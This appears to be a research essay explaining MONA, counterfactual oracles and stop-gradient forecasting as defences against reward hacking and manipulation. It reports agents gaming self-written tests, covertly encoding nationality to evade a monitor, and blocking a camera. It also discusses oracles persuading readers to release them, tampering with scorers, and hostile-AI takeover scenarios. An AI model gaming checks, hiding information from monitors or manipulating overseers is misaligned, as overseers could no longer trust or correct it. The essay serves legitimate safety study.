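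The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. No other procedure would produce actions that Hugh rates more highly. But Arthur can still miss the best action, because an action may have good consequences that Hugh can't anticipate. MONA turns this proposal into a training objective and has the same limitation.

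### Replacing the return

At step $i$ of an episode with $T$ steps, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

which is the immediate reward plus all the discounted reward expected to follow. MONA drops the sum and maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

The first term is the immediate reward from the task. The second is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. An ordinary agent can discover by trial and error that an action leads to reward ten steps later, even if nobody understands why. A MONA agent is rewarded for a later benefit only if the overseer predicted it. To apply the method, an engineer splits each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to the reward, and runs the usual training algorithm.

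The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high, unintended reward through a series of actions. At least two of these actions must be necessary for the reward, and neither may be enough by itself. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward directly, as when a chatbot flatters its user.

Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward so that it no longer favours that behaviour. This fails if nobody notices, which is more likely when a hack takes many steps. The early steps can interfere with the evaluation of later ones, or lead to situations that no human has encountered before. MONA can work even if the overseer doesn't recognise a hack, as long as the overseer doesn't mistake its first step for something useful.

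A causal influence diagram shows which link the method cuts:

```
action ──► current state ──► immediate reward + approval
                │
                ▼
          later states ──► later rewards (not counted)
```

Theorem 3.1 of the paper states that a MONA agent choosing action $a_i$ has a control incentive over the state $s_i$ that the action directly affects and over that step's reward and approval, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over every state and reward until the end of the episode. Both results follow from Everitt and colleagues' path criterion, because later rewards count for the ordinary agent but not for the MONA agent.

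Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to control the approval itself, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The theorem also assumes that no arrow runs from the later states back to the approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens before rating the action, that arrow exists and the proof no longer applies.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

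Farquhar and colleagues built three environments in which ordinary reinforcement learning was likely to produce multi-step hacks. In each comparison, both methods received the same rewards, including those for intermediate steps. They differed only in whether training also credited an early step with later rewards.

In the first environment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote code to solve it. Another language model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The agent earned reward when its code passed its own tests, with a small penalty for length. The researchers measured the code's real quality with separate tests that the agent never saw. They also told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was already so good at these problems that training would have had little to improve.

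The researchers trained ten agents with each method. The ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on the tests they wrote themselves, but lower on the hidden tests. After about 500 training steps, an ordinary agent asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, always using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's built-in sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agents settled on repeating a single test and writing code that returned a constant.

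Ten copies of a trivial test earn full marks in the first step, so the ordinary agent lost no first-step reward by making the second step easy. The same tests would also earn full marks under MONA. The first-step reward doesn't favour varied tests, and easy ones are if anything safer, since the model sometimes gets harder tests wrong. One MONA agent, for example, misspelled "hello" in an expected answer. The MONA agents probably kept writing varied tests because the original model already did so and they had little incentive to stop during training. Both kinds of agent tried easy tests during training, but only the ordinary agents got credit for the easy coding that followed.

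The second environment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent had to summarise an invented loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a separate model penalised any hint of it. The agent then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow (whether income exceeded expenses) predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent relying on cash flow could average at most $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

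Over five runs with each method, the MONA agents came close to that limit and the ordinary agents exceeded it, which they could do only by using nationality. Yet the monitor's average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 for both. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application and kept the same answer as the correct one. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores barely changed. The ordinary agents had learned to pass nationality on in a form that the monitor did not recognise.

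The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The agent still passed nationality on covertly instead of mentioning it openly. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already disposed not to mention nationality before this training. If so, removing the monitor from the reward would not have been enough to keep the summaries honest.

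To test whether this hack depended on both steps, they also gave the ordinary agents' summaries to an untrained model and let it make the decisions. Early in training, the untrained model did nearly as well as the agents, so the hack needed little coordination between the steps. Later, the agents outperformed it by a growing margin because they had learned to write summaries that they themselves could interpret.

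Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is a small grid containing two boxes and a hole. The agent is meant to push one box into the hole, where a camera detects it and ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and collect two rewards. Each box earns 1 and each step subtracts 0.01. Since an episode lasts at most 50 steps, the reward for the second box always exceeds the penalty for the extra steps.

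Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval here from a policy that solves the task as intended, with a reward that penalises the second box. With this approval, agents optimising a single step learned to push in one box, while agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera. Adding noise to the approval made the one-step agents less reliable, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. Without approval, the agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task.

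To test whether MONA agents behave well only because they never come across the hack, the researchers started one set of agents from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behavior in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. This is good evidence that the method changes what training rewards rather than merely limiting what the agent tries.

Farquhar and colleagues report in an appendix on another environment, where they did not find this contrast. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each knew its own limit for every item. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this and earned more by doing it, but they eventually went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training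 two agents at once over long episodes. Because the ordinarily trained agents did not keep colluding, the researchers have no evidence about whether MONA prevents collusion between agents.

### When approval depends on results

A designer might want to base approval on something firmer than an overseer's opinion. One option that seems sensible is to have a frozen copy of the model finish the task after each action, and use the copy's score as the approval for that action. The agent in training can't coordinate with its future self, because a different model takes all the later steps. This resembles decoupled approval, which also separates the agent's actions from what it learns from.

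When Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task, the hack came back. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to take nationality into account without being told to, and changing the nationality on the applications again changed the decisions. Although the frozen model did not learn, the agent's reward still depended on the frozen model's score, and therefore on how the summary affected the later decision, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

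Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What the agent can still be rewarded for |
|---|---|
| 1. Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Steps that would help the overseer's own plan |
| 2. Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Steps whose value the overseer can see |
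| 3. Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Hacks that the predictor foresees and the overseer doesn't |
| 4. Finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the score | Hacks that the overseer might complete by accident |
| 5. Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| 6. Has the agent finish the task in reality and uses the final reward | Everything that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

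Their main experiments with language models used the second construction, which they expect will often be the right one. The first is stricter but probably too restrictive, because it requires an overseer who could carry out the whole plan, and judging a plan is usually easier than devising and executing one. The frozen model shows how the fourth can fail. The fifth still gives some protection, because the agent can't learn to exploit real-world features that the simulator leaves out.

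The third construction shows that keeping real outcomes out of the approval isn't enough. If a prediction market supplied the approval in the loan task, traders who noticed the hidden nationality would bet on a high score without having to explain why. The overseer would reward the hack without understanding it. An accurate forecast of a flawed score has the same flaws as the score, so the overseer has to predict whether the result will be *good*, which is harder to check than a prediction of its score.

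The same point applies to two theorems about how capable a MONA agent can be. The first is that MONA finds an optimal policy if the approval equals the future reward that an optimal policy would earn. "Optimal" here refers to the reward as the designers wrote it, so if the approval in Camera Dropbox had met this condition, the agent would have learned to block the camera. The experiment avoided this because its approval came from the corrected reward.

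In the second theorem, the approval is the future reward that a given expert would earn after the agent's action. At each step, the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. A standard result in reinforcement learning guarantees that a policy that does this everywhere performs at least as well as the expert. MONA can therefore produce an agent that outperforms its overseer, whereas perfect imitation could only match it. The overseer's foresight still limits what the agent learns.

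Outcomes can also influence training more slowly, through an outer loop. If the raters saw each month which approved plans had scored best, they might start approving similar plans without knowing why those had worked. Choosing between finished agents by their total reward would be a more obvious mistake, and in the programming experiment it would have favoured the ordinary agents.

### Longer horizons and a learned overseer

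A designer can trade some of MONA's safety for capability by letting the agent plan a few steps ahead. In *M-step myopia*, the agent optimises the task rewards over the next $M$ steps, and the overseer's approval covers only what comes after them. Setting $M = 1$ gives MONA, and setting $M$ to the length of the episode gives ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike a discount factor, this method counts task rewards within the $M$ steps in full and ignores later ones.

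In Camera Dropbox, longer horizons generally made the agents perform better but hack more often. Farquhar and colleagues built another version with four partly transparent boxes and varied how many it took to block the camera. When it took more boxes, the agents learned to hack only at longer horizons. This suggests choosing a horizon shorter than the shortest dangerous hack. But the designers of a real system won't know how long that hack is, and they might not need MONA if they could list the hacks.

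The horizon doesn't strictly limit the length of a hack. An agent looking two steps ahead can carry out a five-step hack by accident if the first steps happen to bring immediate reward. More foresight doesn't always raise the return. In a three-step example from the paper, an agent looking one step ahead earns 91 and an agent looking two steps ahead earns −91. When the horizon is longer than one step, later rewards also influence how the agent will act at later steps, and therefore the value of its present action. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the effects are hard to predict. They think that finding a long hack by accident is much less dangerous than searching for one, which seems right, but they have no proof that rules out such accidents.

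The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already knew the intended solution, which a real overseer would not have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tried replacing that policy with a learned overseer. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data the MONA team had released, without repeating the full training. In those data, ordinary agents hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, compared with 0.0% and 99.9% for MONA agents.

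The learned overseer consisted of two simple classifiers trained on examples of play. One estimated the probability that the agent was behaving as intended, and the other estimated the probability that it was hacking. The approval was the difference between the two. With the best version, the agent was never observed hacking, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

Heath trained these agents for between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and mostly did one run per setting. The best version had 1,536 steps, or only about 30 full-length episodes. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little chance to learn to block the camera and push in two. The result is therefore equally weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe and that it makes agents incapable. The second classifier also needs labelled examples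 of hacking, but MONA is meant for hacks that the overseer can't recognise, so nobody could label them.

### What the overseer can't foresee

The standard example of what MONA gives up is the 37th move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, made in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to leading players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer rating each move by how useful it looked would probably have rated this one badly, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it.

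MONA isn't needed for Go, because winning is what the designers want. In a task with a flawed reward, a high-scoring plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and people can't always tell which. MONA discourages both kinds of plan, so whether it is worth using depends on how much harm a bad plan could do and how much better the good ones are than the plans an overseer would approve.

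MONA does not prevent reward hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, an agent could write code that recognised each of its own tests and returned the stored answer, though the penalty for long code made this unattractive. A chatbot could also still learn to tell users what they want to hear, because a flattering reply earns approval immediately. Letting the agent explain its action before the overseer rates it would help the overseer see the benefits of unfamiliar plans, but it would also make single-step hacking more likely, because the agent could learn to write persuasive explanations.

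The designer has some choice over what counts as a single step. Most environments have a natural unit, such as one turn in a conversation or one request to a website. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided it is too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in. A more capable agent can do more within each step, so the safe size shrinks as agents improve, and nobody knows how to calculate it. Smaller steps also mean more approvals for each task. At one minute per step, a person would need nearly 17 hours to rate a single attempt at a 1,000-step task.

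The MONA paper advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because they were weak enough, and their uses low-stakes enough, that developers could expect to detect and patch reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring first, but cautioned that training an agent against a monitor might teach it to evade the monitor. In their example, an agent trained to make money starts sending phishing emails that contain malicious code. A scanner could catch the code, but if the developers penalised the agent whenever the scanner raised an alarm, ordinary training might teach it to disguise the code. Under MONA, disguising the code would bring no extra reward, because it wouldn't look like a useful step to the overseer.

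They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria. They therefore suggest considering MONA earlier for any safety property where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. However, the protection covers only what training rewards. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, has questioned the value of myopic training because a model might still learn to pursue longer-term goals of its own.

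### Adoption and newer tests

No public evidence suggests that a developer has adopted MONA for a deployed model. Google DeepMind (April 2025) cited it as part of its research on keeping AI systems' long-term planning understandable to humans. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe it as an alternative strategy that their team has explored. They also mention several safety measures that Google had put into use, including monitors for agents deployed inside the company, but don't include MONA among them.

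Practical obstacles may explain part of this. Rohin Shah, who leads the team and helped develop MONA, told Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that Google's Gemini models have to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly affect the others. Shah wasn't discussing MONA, but replacing the training objective is a more invasive change than adding a monitor around a finished model.

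In the same interview, Shah was somewhat reassured that reinforcement learning was then running over periods of a week at most. Training of that length seemed more likely to teach models to pursue short-term reward than to give them ambitious long-term goals. That may be so, but a week leaves room for far longer hacks than the two-step ones in the MONA experiments, so the case for not using the method is weaker than it was when training episodes were short.

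Newer tests confirm that language-model agents exploit flaws in how people evaluate them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites evaluations by the research organisation METR that found reward hacking in OpenAI's o3 and similar behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benchmark itself gives agents longer tasks that involve using tools, and compares closely related models to study how hacking is associated with reinforcement learning. It evaluates one defence, hardening the environment so that there is less to exploit. Such tests can measure how often finished models hack, but they don't isolate the effect of denying early steps credit for later rewards. The two-step experiments of 2025 remain the main direct evidence that MONA works in language models.

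Developers and researchers have adopted rewards for individual steps much more widely. Training a chatbot on human ratings of single replies is close to MONA, because each reply earns credit only for how good it looks to the rater. For longer tasks, many researchers use process supervision, which rewards the steps of a solution, either alongside the final answer or instead of it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that includes MONA among its remedies, explains that this is attractive because nothing constrains an agent's steps if it earns reward only for the final state.

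Unlike MONA, however, process supervision under the usual training algorithms still gives each step credit for the rewards of all the steps after it, so the agent learns to follow a process that both looks good and leads to a high final score. The ordinary agents in the MONA experiments received rewards for every step and still learned multi-step hacks. Some methods also base a step's reward on the task's outcome, which MONA forbids. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists one for writing code, called Posterior-GRPO, in which the reward for a model's reasoning depends on the result of running the code. This makes it harder to earn reward with plausible but useless reasoning, but it also lets outcomes influence which reasoning the training reinforces.

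Rewarding steps can also create new hacks. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models trained on a reward that combined a score for each step of a solution with a verdict on the whole. When the average step score made up 40% of the reward, the models learned to write more and more steps, presumably because easy, correct ones raised the average. Under a different formula without a penalty on steps, they wrote each solution as a single step. In a third case, they appended unrelated problems that they had already solved.

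These models could decide for themselves where one step ended and the next began. MONA avoids that by ending a step only when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. But a long chain of reasoning with no reward inside it then counts as a single step, however many decisions it contains, and the overseer has to judge it as a whole.

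## Scoring an oracle only on answers nobody reads

MONA would be a poor way to train a forecaster because it keeps outcomes out of the reward, and only the outcome can show whether a forecast was right. A counterfactual oracle learns from outcomes, but only those its answer could not have influenced. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed this design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. Each answer has a small chance of an erasure event, in which a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer.

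Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, as a worst case, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would persuade its readers to release it, after which it would collect the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. A counterfactual oracle would gain nothing from it, because its reward is already fixed at zero if people read the answer, and an unread answer can't persuade anyone to release it.

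### The expected value given erasure

Let $F$ be the quantity in question, such as a company's profit next year, and let $o$ be the oracle's answer. $E$ is the erasure event, and $I_E$ equals 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. With a proper scoring rule $S$, the reward is $R = I_E \times S(F, o)$. Cases without an erasure contribute nothing, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\left[S(F,o) \mid E\right].$$

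As long as the oracle can't affect $P(E)$, that factor is a constant, and the best answer is the one that scores best given an erasure. Take squared error with its sign reversed, and write $\mu$ for $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[S(F,o) \mid E\right] = -(o-\mu)^2 - \mathrm{Var}(F \mid E).$$

An ordinary forecaster can influence both $\mu$ and the variance, so it can raise its score by making events more certain. Here nobody has read $o$, so the oracle influences neither, and its expected score is highest at $o = \mu$.

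The condition on $P(E)$ is important because an oracle that could influence the draw would do best by avoiding erasure altogether. Under squared error a perfect answer scores 0, which is also the reward for any answer that people read. The oracle must also be unable to predict the draw, or it could answer accurately when nobody was going to read the answer and write anything at all when somebody was. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a closely related scheme in which the decision to use a case for training comes only after the system has dealt with it.

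Everitt and colleagues draw the design as a twin network, a diagram that contains two versions of the world with a shared past:

```
           ┌──► world where people read the answer
answer ────┤
           └──► score ◄── world where nobody reads the answer
```

No path runs from the answer through either world to the score, so the oracle has no control incentive over what happens in them.

Wei Dai, the critic of BoMAI, restated the idea in machine-learning terms in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019). In his reading, the oracle is an ordinary supervised learner that keeps training while in use. Its training examples are a random sample of the questions people actually ask, and its answers don't affect the correct labels. An erasure means that the current question has become a training example. Sampling this way keeps the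 training set current as users' questions change, whereas a fixed set goes out of date.

### Forecasting the profits of 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the forecasts, the companies' profits run from 25 for the first down to 0 for the last. If people do see them, investors and customers respond, and each company's profit becomes 70% of what it would have earned with the forecast unseen, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earns $4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8$ after a public forecast of 6. The only public forecast that would come true for this company is 10.5, the solution to $o = 4.2 + 0.6\,o$.

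| Profit if nobody reads the forecast (and the oracle's forecast) | Profit once people read that forecast | Self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 10.5 |
| 15 | 19.5 | 26.25 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 43.75 |

The oracle was a small neural network that took a company's number and predicted its profit. It learned only from erasures, and its error on unread answers fell to zero. Its error on the answers people used did not, because a company that would have earned $b$ earns $1.3b$ when people use the answer. The squared error is then $0.09\,b^2$, which averages about 19.1 over the 26 companies.

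The oracle still raises each profit by 30%, because the method removes its credit for influencing profits but doesn't limit that influence. A forecaster scored on public forecasts would do best with the self-consistent figures, which raise every profit by 75% and have no error. An engineer who compared the two by the accuracy of their public forecasts would therefore keep the one that makes its own forecasts come true. To avoid this, engineers have to compare oracles on unread answers too.

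The experiment is weak evidence of safety. The network could output only a number, and it never received feedback from a forecast that people had read, so it had no opportunity to learn manipulation. The experiment does clearly show how far a correct counterfactual answer can be from what happens when people read it.

### Warnings that work

Users sometimes want that gap. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that people who ask about future risks hope the answers will be self-negating, because they intend to prevent whatever the oracle predicts.

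Suppose a car has an 80% chance of crashing. The driver brakes only if the system announces a risk above 60%, and braking cuts the risk to 5%. No announcement can be accurate, since anything above 60% makes the true risk 5% and anything else leaves it at 80%. A system scored by squared error on announcements the driver hears does best by announcing exactly 60%, which is just too low to make the driver brake. Its expected loss is then 0.20, compared with at least 0.35 for any higher announcement. A counterfactual oracle announces 80%, the driver brakes, and the oracle isn't penalized for the crash that didn't happen, because it is scored only on announcements nobody hears.

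The oracle learns only from erased answers, so if erasures happen 1% of the time, users ask a hundred questions on average for each training example. When an answer is erased, nobody gets the oracle's warning about any disaster it predicted. A lower erasure rate would leave fewer people unwarned but would slow learning further. Designers can get more data per erasure by asking many questions under one erasure event and adding up the scores, but all of that data comes from the same stretch of history.

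The scoring also has to be automatic, because a person who read the hidden answer to grade it could be influenced by it. This restricts the questions to things that a machine can look up or measure. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody commits to trying the treatment after an erasure and recording the result, so that there is something to score the answer against.

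Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions that respect these limits. In Armstrong's own example, users are choosing among a million research projects. They commit to funding two random teams for a year and comparing their results if an erasure happens, then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat its rival. Wei Dai won the prize for questions to a counterfactual oracle. One winning entry was to ask for the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, over some future period. After an erasure, researchers write their posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the prediction resembles the most popular ones. When there is no erasure, the researchers get work they would have done themselves, but sooner.

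Wei Dai extended this to predicting the contents of any newspaper or journal, but noticed that an oracle can't learn to predict disasters that would destroy it or its scoring system, because those events never produce a score. Its forecasts would therefore look reassuring about the worst events. Another entrant suggested crediting the oracle in advance as if an attack were coming, then correcting the score afterwards. Wei Dai thought a trained oracle would still never learn to forecast a successful attack, because it would have no surviving experience of one. But if such attacks sometimes fail, the oracle could learn to predict the failures, and users could treat a forecast of a failed attack as an alarm.

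A newer objection, from Heitzig (2026) in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, is that the design has the oracle answer the wrong question. Someone who asks a question intends to read the answer, Heitzig argues, so the premise that nobody will read it is false from the start. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values instead. The set must contain the outcome of every way of reading it, including a reader's decision to believe only part of it, and nothing else. The oracle reports the smallest such set, so it cannot choose among several self-fulfilling answers. For simple questions, this set is typically a range from the outcome when the oracle gives no information to a self-consistent value. For the company that would have earned 6, the range would be 6 to 10.5.

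The objection matters for a company drawing up a budget, which needs to know the profit it will actually make, but much less for the driver, who needs to know about the crash that braking will prevent. A range from 5% to 80% would be true but not very useful.

### Other answers in the erased world

The derivation assumes that an erasure removes the oracle's influence on the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid users to put the same question to another oracle afterwards. For example, suppose a user asks about the company that would have earned 6, the answer is erased, and the user asks a second oracle and stops there. The second oracle forecasts 6, and people read its forecast 99% of the time. The average profit after the first erasure is then $0.99 \times 7.8 + 0.01 \times 6 = 7.782$, and the first oracle learns to forecast that figure.

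If users keep asking until an answer gets through, every oracle is in the same position, and its forecast has to satisfy

$$o = 0.99\,(4.2 + 0.6\,o) + 0.01\,o.$$

The last term covers another erasure, after which the situation repeats. The solution is 10.5, the self-consistent forecast, so the erasures have achieved nothing.

This can happen without anyone breaking the rule. If several firms run oracles on the same stock market, investors can still read the other firms' forecasts when one firm's forecast is withheld. Each oracle then learns from outcomes that the others have influenced. A commenter on Wei Dai's post noted that the firms could avoid this by sharing one random draw, so that all their forecasts are withheld at the same time. Competing firms would have little reason to agree to that.

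In the contest discussion, Christiano questioned whether it is bad for training to settle on a fixed point, since this need not involve powerful optimisation against people. The distinction is fair, and the result is harmless for the 26 companies. But it may be harmful when the newspaper's AI forecasts bank runs, because one of the fixed points is a forecast that ruins the bank.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, entered a design that deliberately makes oracles depend on one another. After an erasure, a human answers the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and a program compares the human's answer with the oracle's hidden answer. Wei Dai worried that the oracle might answer the smaller questions so as to make the human's conclusion easiest to predict. Christiano replied that an oracle optimising only its score on the current question has no reason to do this,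 and that an oracle with wider aims would be dangerous anyway.

But another commenter described an oracle that answers every question with a convincing argument that the reader should return that same argument. This answer would score perfectly on every question whose smaller questions get a reply, because a human who receives the argument as help would return it as the conclusion, matching the oracle's hidden answer. Hiding the replies to the smaller questions too would prevent this, but Wei Dai pointed out that people would then have to work through the whole tree of questions by hand, and such trees grow exponentially.

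An accurate answer can also be dangerous if it predicts a message written by a hostile AI. One entrant suggested asking the oracle for the message that its users would most want to send back to themselves after a week without its answer. If a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message, and the oracle would show it to people in the world where the takeover hadn't happened. If forecasts overlapped, a message from a hostile AI decades ahead could lead people to create a hostile AI sooner, which could then write an earlier message, and so on back in time.

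The entrant first concluded that nobody should use oracles with long answers, but later settled on a remedy for the chains. After an erasure, users would stop consulting oracles for the length of the forecast period, and "erasure insurance" would compensate clients for the wait. Even with this remedy, a message could still come back one step. Wei Dai added that the hostile AI would have to make a sacrifice in its own world for the sake of a world it would never see, which not every AI would do.

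### Tampering with the scorer

Armstrong and O'Rourke concluded that their designs were "both safe and useful", but Wei Dai thought this description was wrong or misleading. One reason is that the proof treats the score as a mathematical function of $F$ and $o$, while in practice a physical machine computes it. Commenting on Wei Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that making this machine hard to hack is the same problem as building a box that a superintelligence can't escape from.

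Wei Dai answered that the risk should be much smaller if the machine stores the answer untouched, obtains the outcome independently and then computes a simple distance between them. This seems right for accidental errors and weak systems. But after further discussion, Wei Dai withdrew the claim that reward hacking can't happen in this set-up. A model that minimises the true distance behaves just like one that minimises the machine's reading until an opportunity to tamper arises, so nobody can tell them apart by their training scores. Even a model that minimises the true distance could do so by changing the outcome if it escaped its box. A capable oracle might also work out self-fulfilling answers by itself, although training never rewarded one.

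Someone other than the oracle might take control of the scorer. Wei Dai described an oracle that expects a hostile government or AI to seize its scoring system before the outcome is known. The highest-scoring answer would then be whichever one the new owner chose to reward.

An outer loop can also reward an oracle for the effects of its answers, even if engineers score only the unread ones. People read the other 99%, and those answers change the world in which later questions arise. For example, public forecasts that made profits steadier would make the next unread forecast easier to get right. If engineers selected oracles by their scores over a year, they would favour those whose earlier answers had this effect, just as population-based training favoured recommenders that had made their users more predictable.

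A commenter gave an example in which this happens without explicit comparison over time. The learner keeps its parameters if it succeeds in the current episode and redraws them at random if it fails. Over a long run, it ends up with parameters that keep succeeding, which may include ones that make later episodes easier. Gradient descent has no obvious mechanism like this, because each update improves the answer to the current question without taking later ones into account.

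### Erasing only in the model, or limiting the answer

Holtman avoids erasing real answers by having the oracle plan as if its answers were always erased. The oracle learns a model of the real world from its records, then makes a second version of that model, the planning world, in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that best predicts what happens in the planning world and shows that answer to people in the real one. Users see every answer, so training never requires hiding a warning of a disaster from them.

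The difficulty is now in the learning, because nobody in the real world ever sees a blank screen and so the records contain no examples of what the oracle has to predict. Holtman suggests using occasions when people received an answer to some unrelated question, which told them as little about the present one as a blank screen would. This is sensible as long as those people are otherwise like the people who ask the present question. People who ask about a bank's solvency may already be nervous about it, while people who ask about the weather probably aren't. Real erasures don't have this problem because they happen at random. Holtman's version also leaves the problem of second oracles unsolved, since people in the planning world may respond to a blank screen by consulting one.

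*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an early proposal for Scientist AI, likewise suggests asking what would happen if the answer had no effect on the world. It warns that if this premise contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined, and any number could count as correct. It also proposes having a second copy of the system judge whether the first copy's answer is safe to show people.

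Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits the oracle's influence without separating its reward from the effects of its answers. The oracle picks from a short list of answers that its designers believe are safe, in the simplest case "yes" and "no". People act on the answer, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next, so it can still gain from a self-fulfilling answer. But it has few answers to choose from and can't write a persuasive message.

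In return, users can ask questions that a machine couldn't grade. For example, they could fund the research project the oracle recommends and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they judge its project to be. The design suits questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. It works badly when naming an unlikely option makes it likely, as when investors buy an obscure share because of a tip.

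Combining short answers can undo the protection. If designers trust messages of up to 5 bits, they can let an oracle choose among 32 options. A question with 1,024 possible answers needs 10 bits, so they might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. The two halves could be harmless separately but dangerous together. To prevent this, the designers have to check and reward the first half before they ask for the second, which is possible only if half an answer can be right or wrong by itself.

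## Stopping gradients through a forecast's effect on the world

A counterfactual oracle learns only from forecasts that nobody reads, a small fraction of those it makes. A stop-gradient forecaster can learn from all its forecasts, including the ones people act on. The forecast still affects the event, and the event still determines the score, but the learning algorithm treats the event's probability as a constant when computing each update. Training therefore rewards the forecaster for matching the event but not for influencing it.

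Let $f(p)$ again be the probability of the event once people have heard the forecast $p$, and let $S(p,q)$ be the expected score for announcing $p$ when the true probability is $q$. The *performative optimum* is the forecast with the highest score when its own effect counts:

$$p_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_p\; S(p, f(p)).$$

A forecast is *performatively stable* if no other forecast would score better against the probability that this one has produced:

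$$p_{\text{st}} = \arg\max_p\; S(p, f(p_{\text{st}})).$$

Here $f(p_{\text{st}})$ stays fixed while $p$ varies.

Suppose the event is that a startup reaches its funding target, and a favourable forecast attracts investors, so that $f(p) = 0.3 + 0.6p$. With squared error, sign reversed, the expected score is

$$-(p-f(p))^2 - f(p)(1-f(p)) = -0.3 + 0.2p^2.$$

| Forecast | True probability | Expected score | Push on the forecast, effect held fixed | Push on the forecast, effect counted |
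|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.30 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | −0.25 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.1875 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.2 | +0.4 |

The only correct forecast is 0.75. A forecaster that exploits its influence announces 1, although the true probability is then 0.9, because making the event more certain raises its score by more than the error lowers it.

The last two columns are slopes of the score. The full slope has two parts:

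$$2\,(f(p)-p) \;+\; f'(p)\,(2p-1).$$

The first part of the gradient moves the forecast towards the truth, and the second rewards the forecaster for influencing the outcome. A stop-gradient removes the second part. When the forecast is 0.75, the first part is zero, so a forecaster trained with a stop-gradient stays there. Without the stop-gradient, the second part would push the forecast towards 1.

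Treutlein and Hudson proved that under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. For any fixed probability $q$, the best forecast is $q$ itself, so a forecast $p$ can be the best response to its own effect only if $p = f(p)$.

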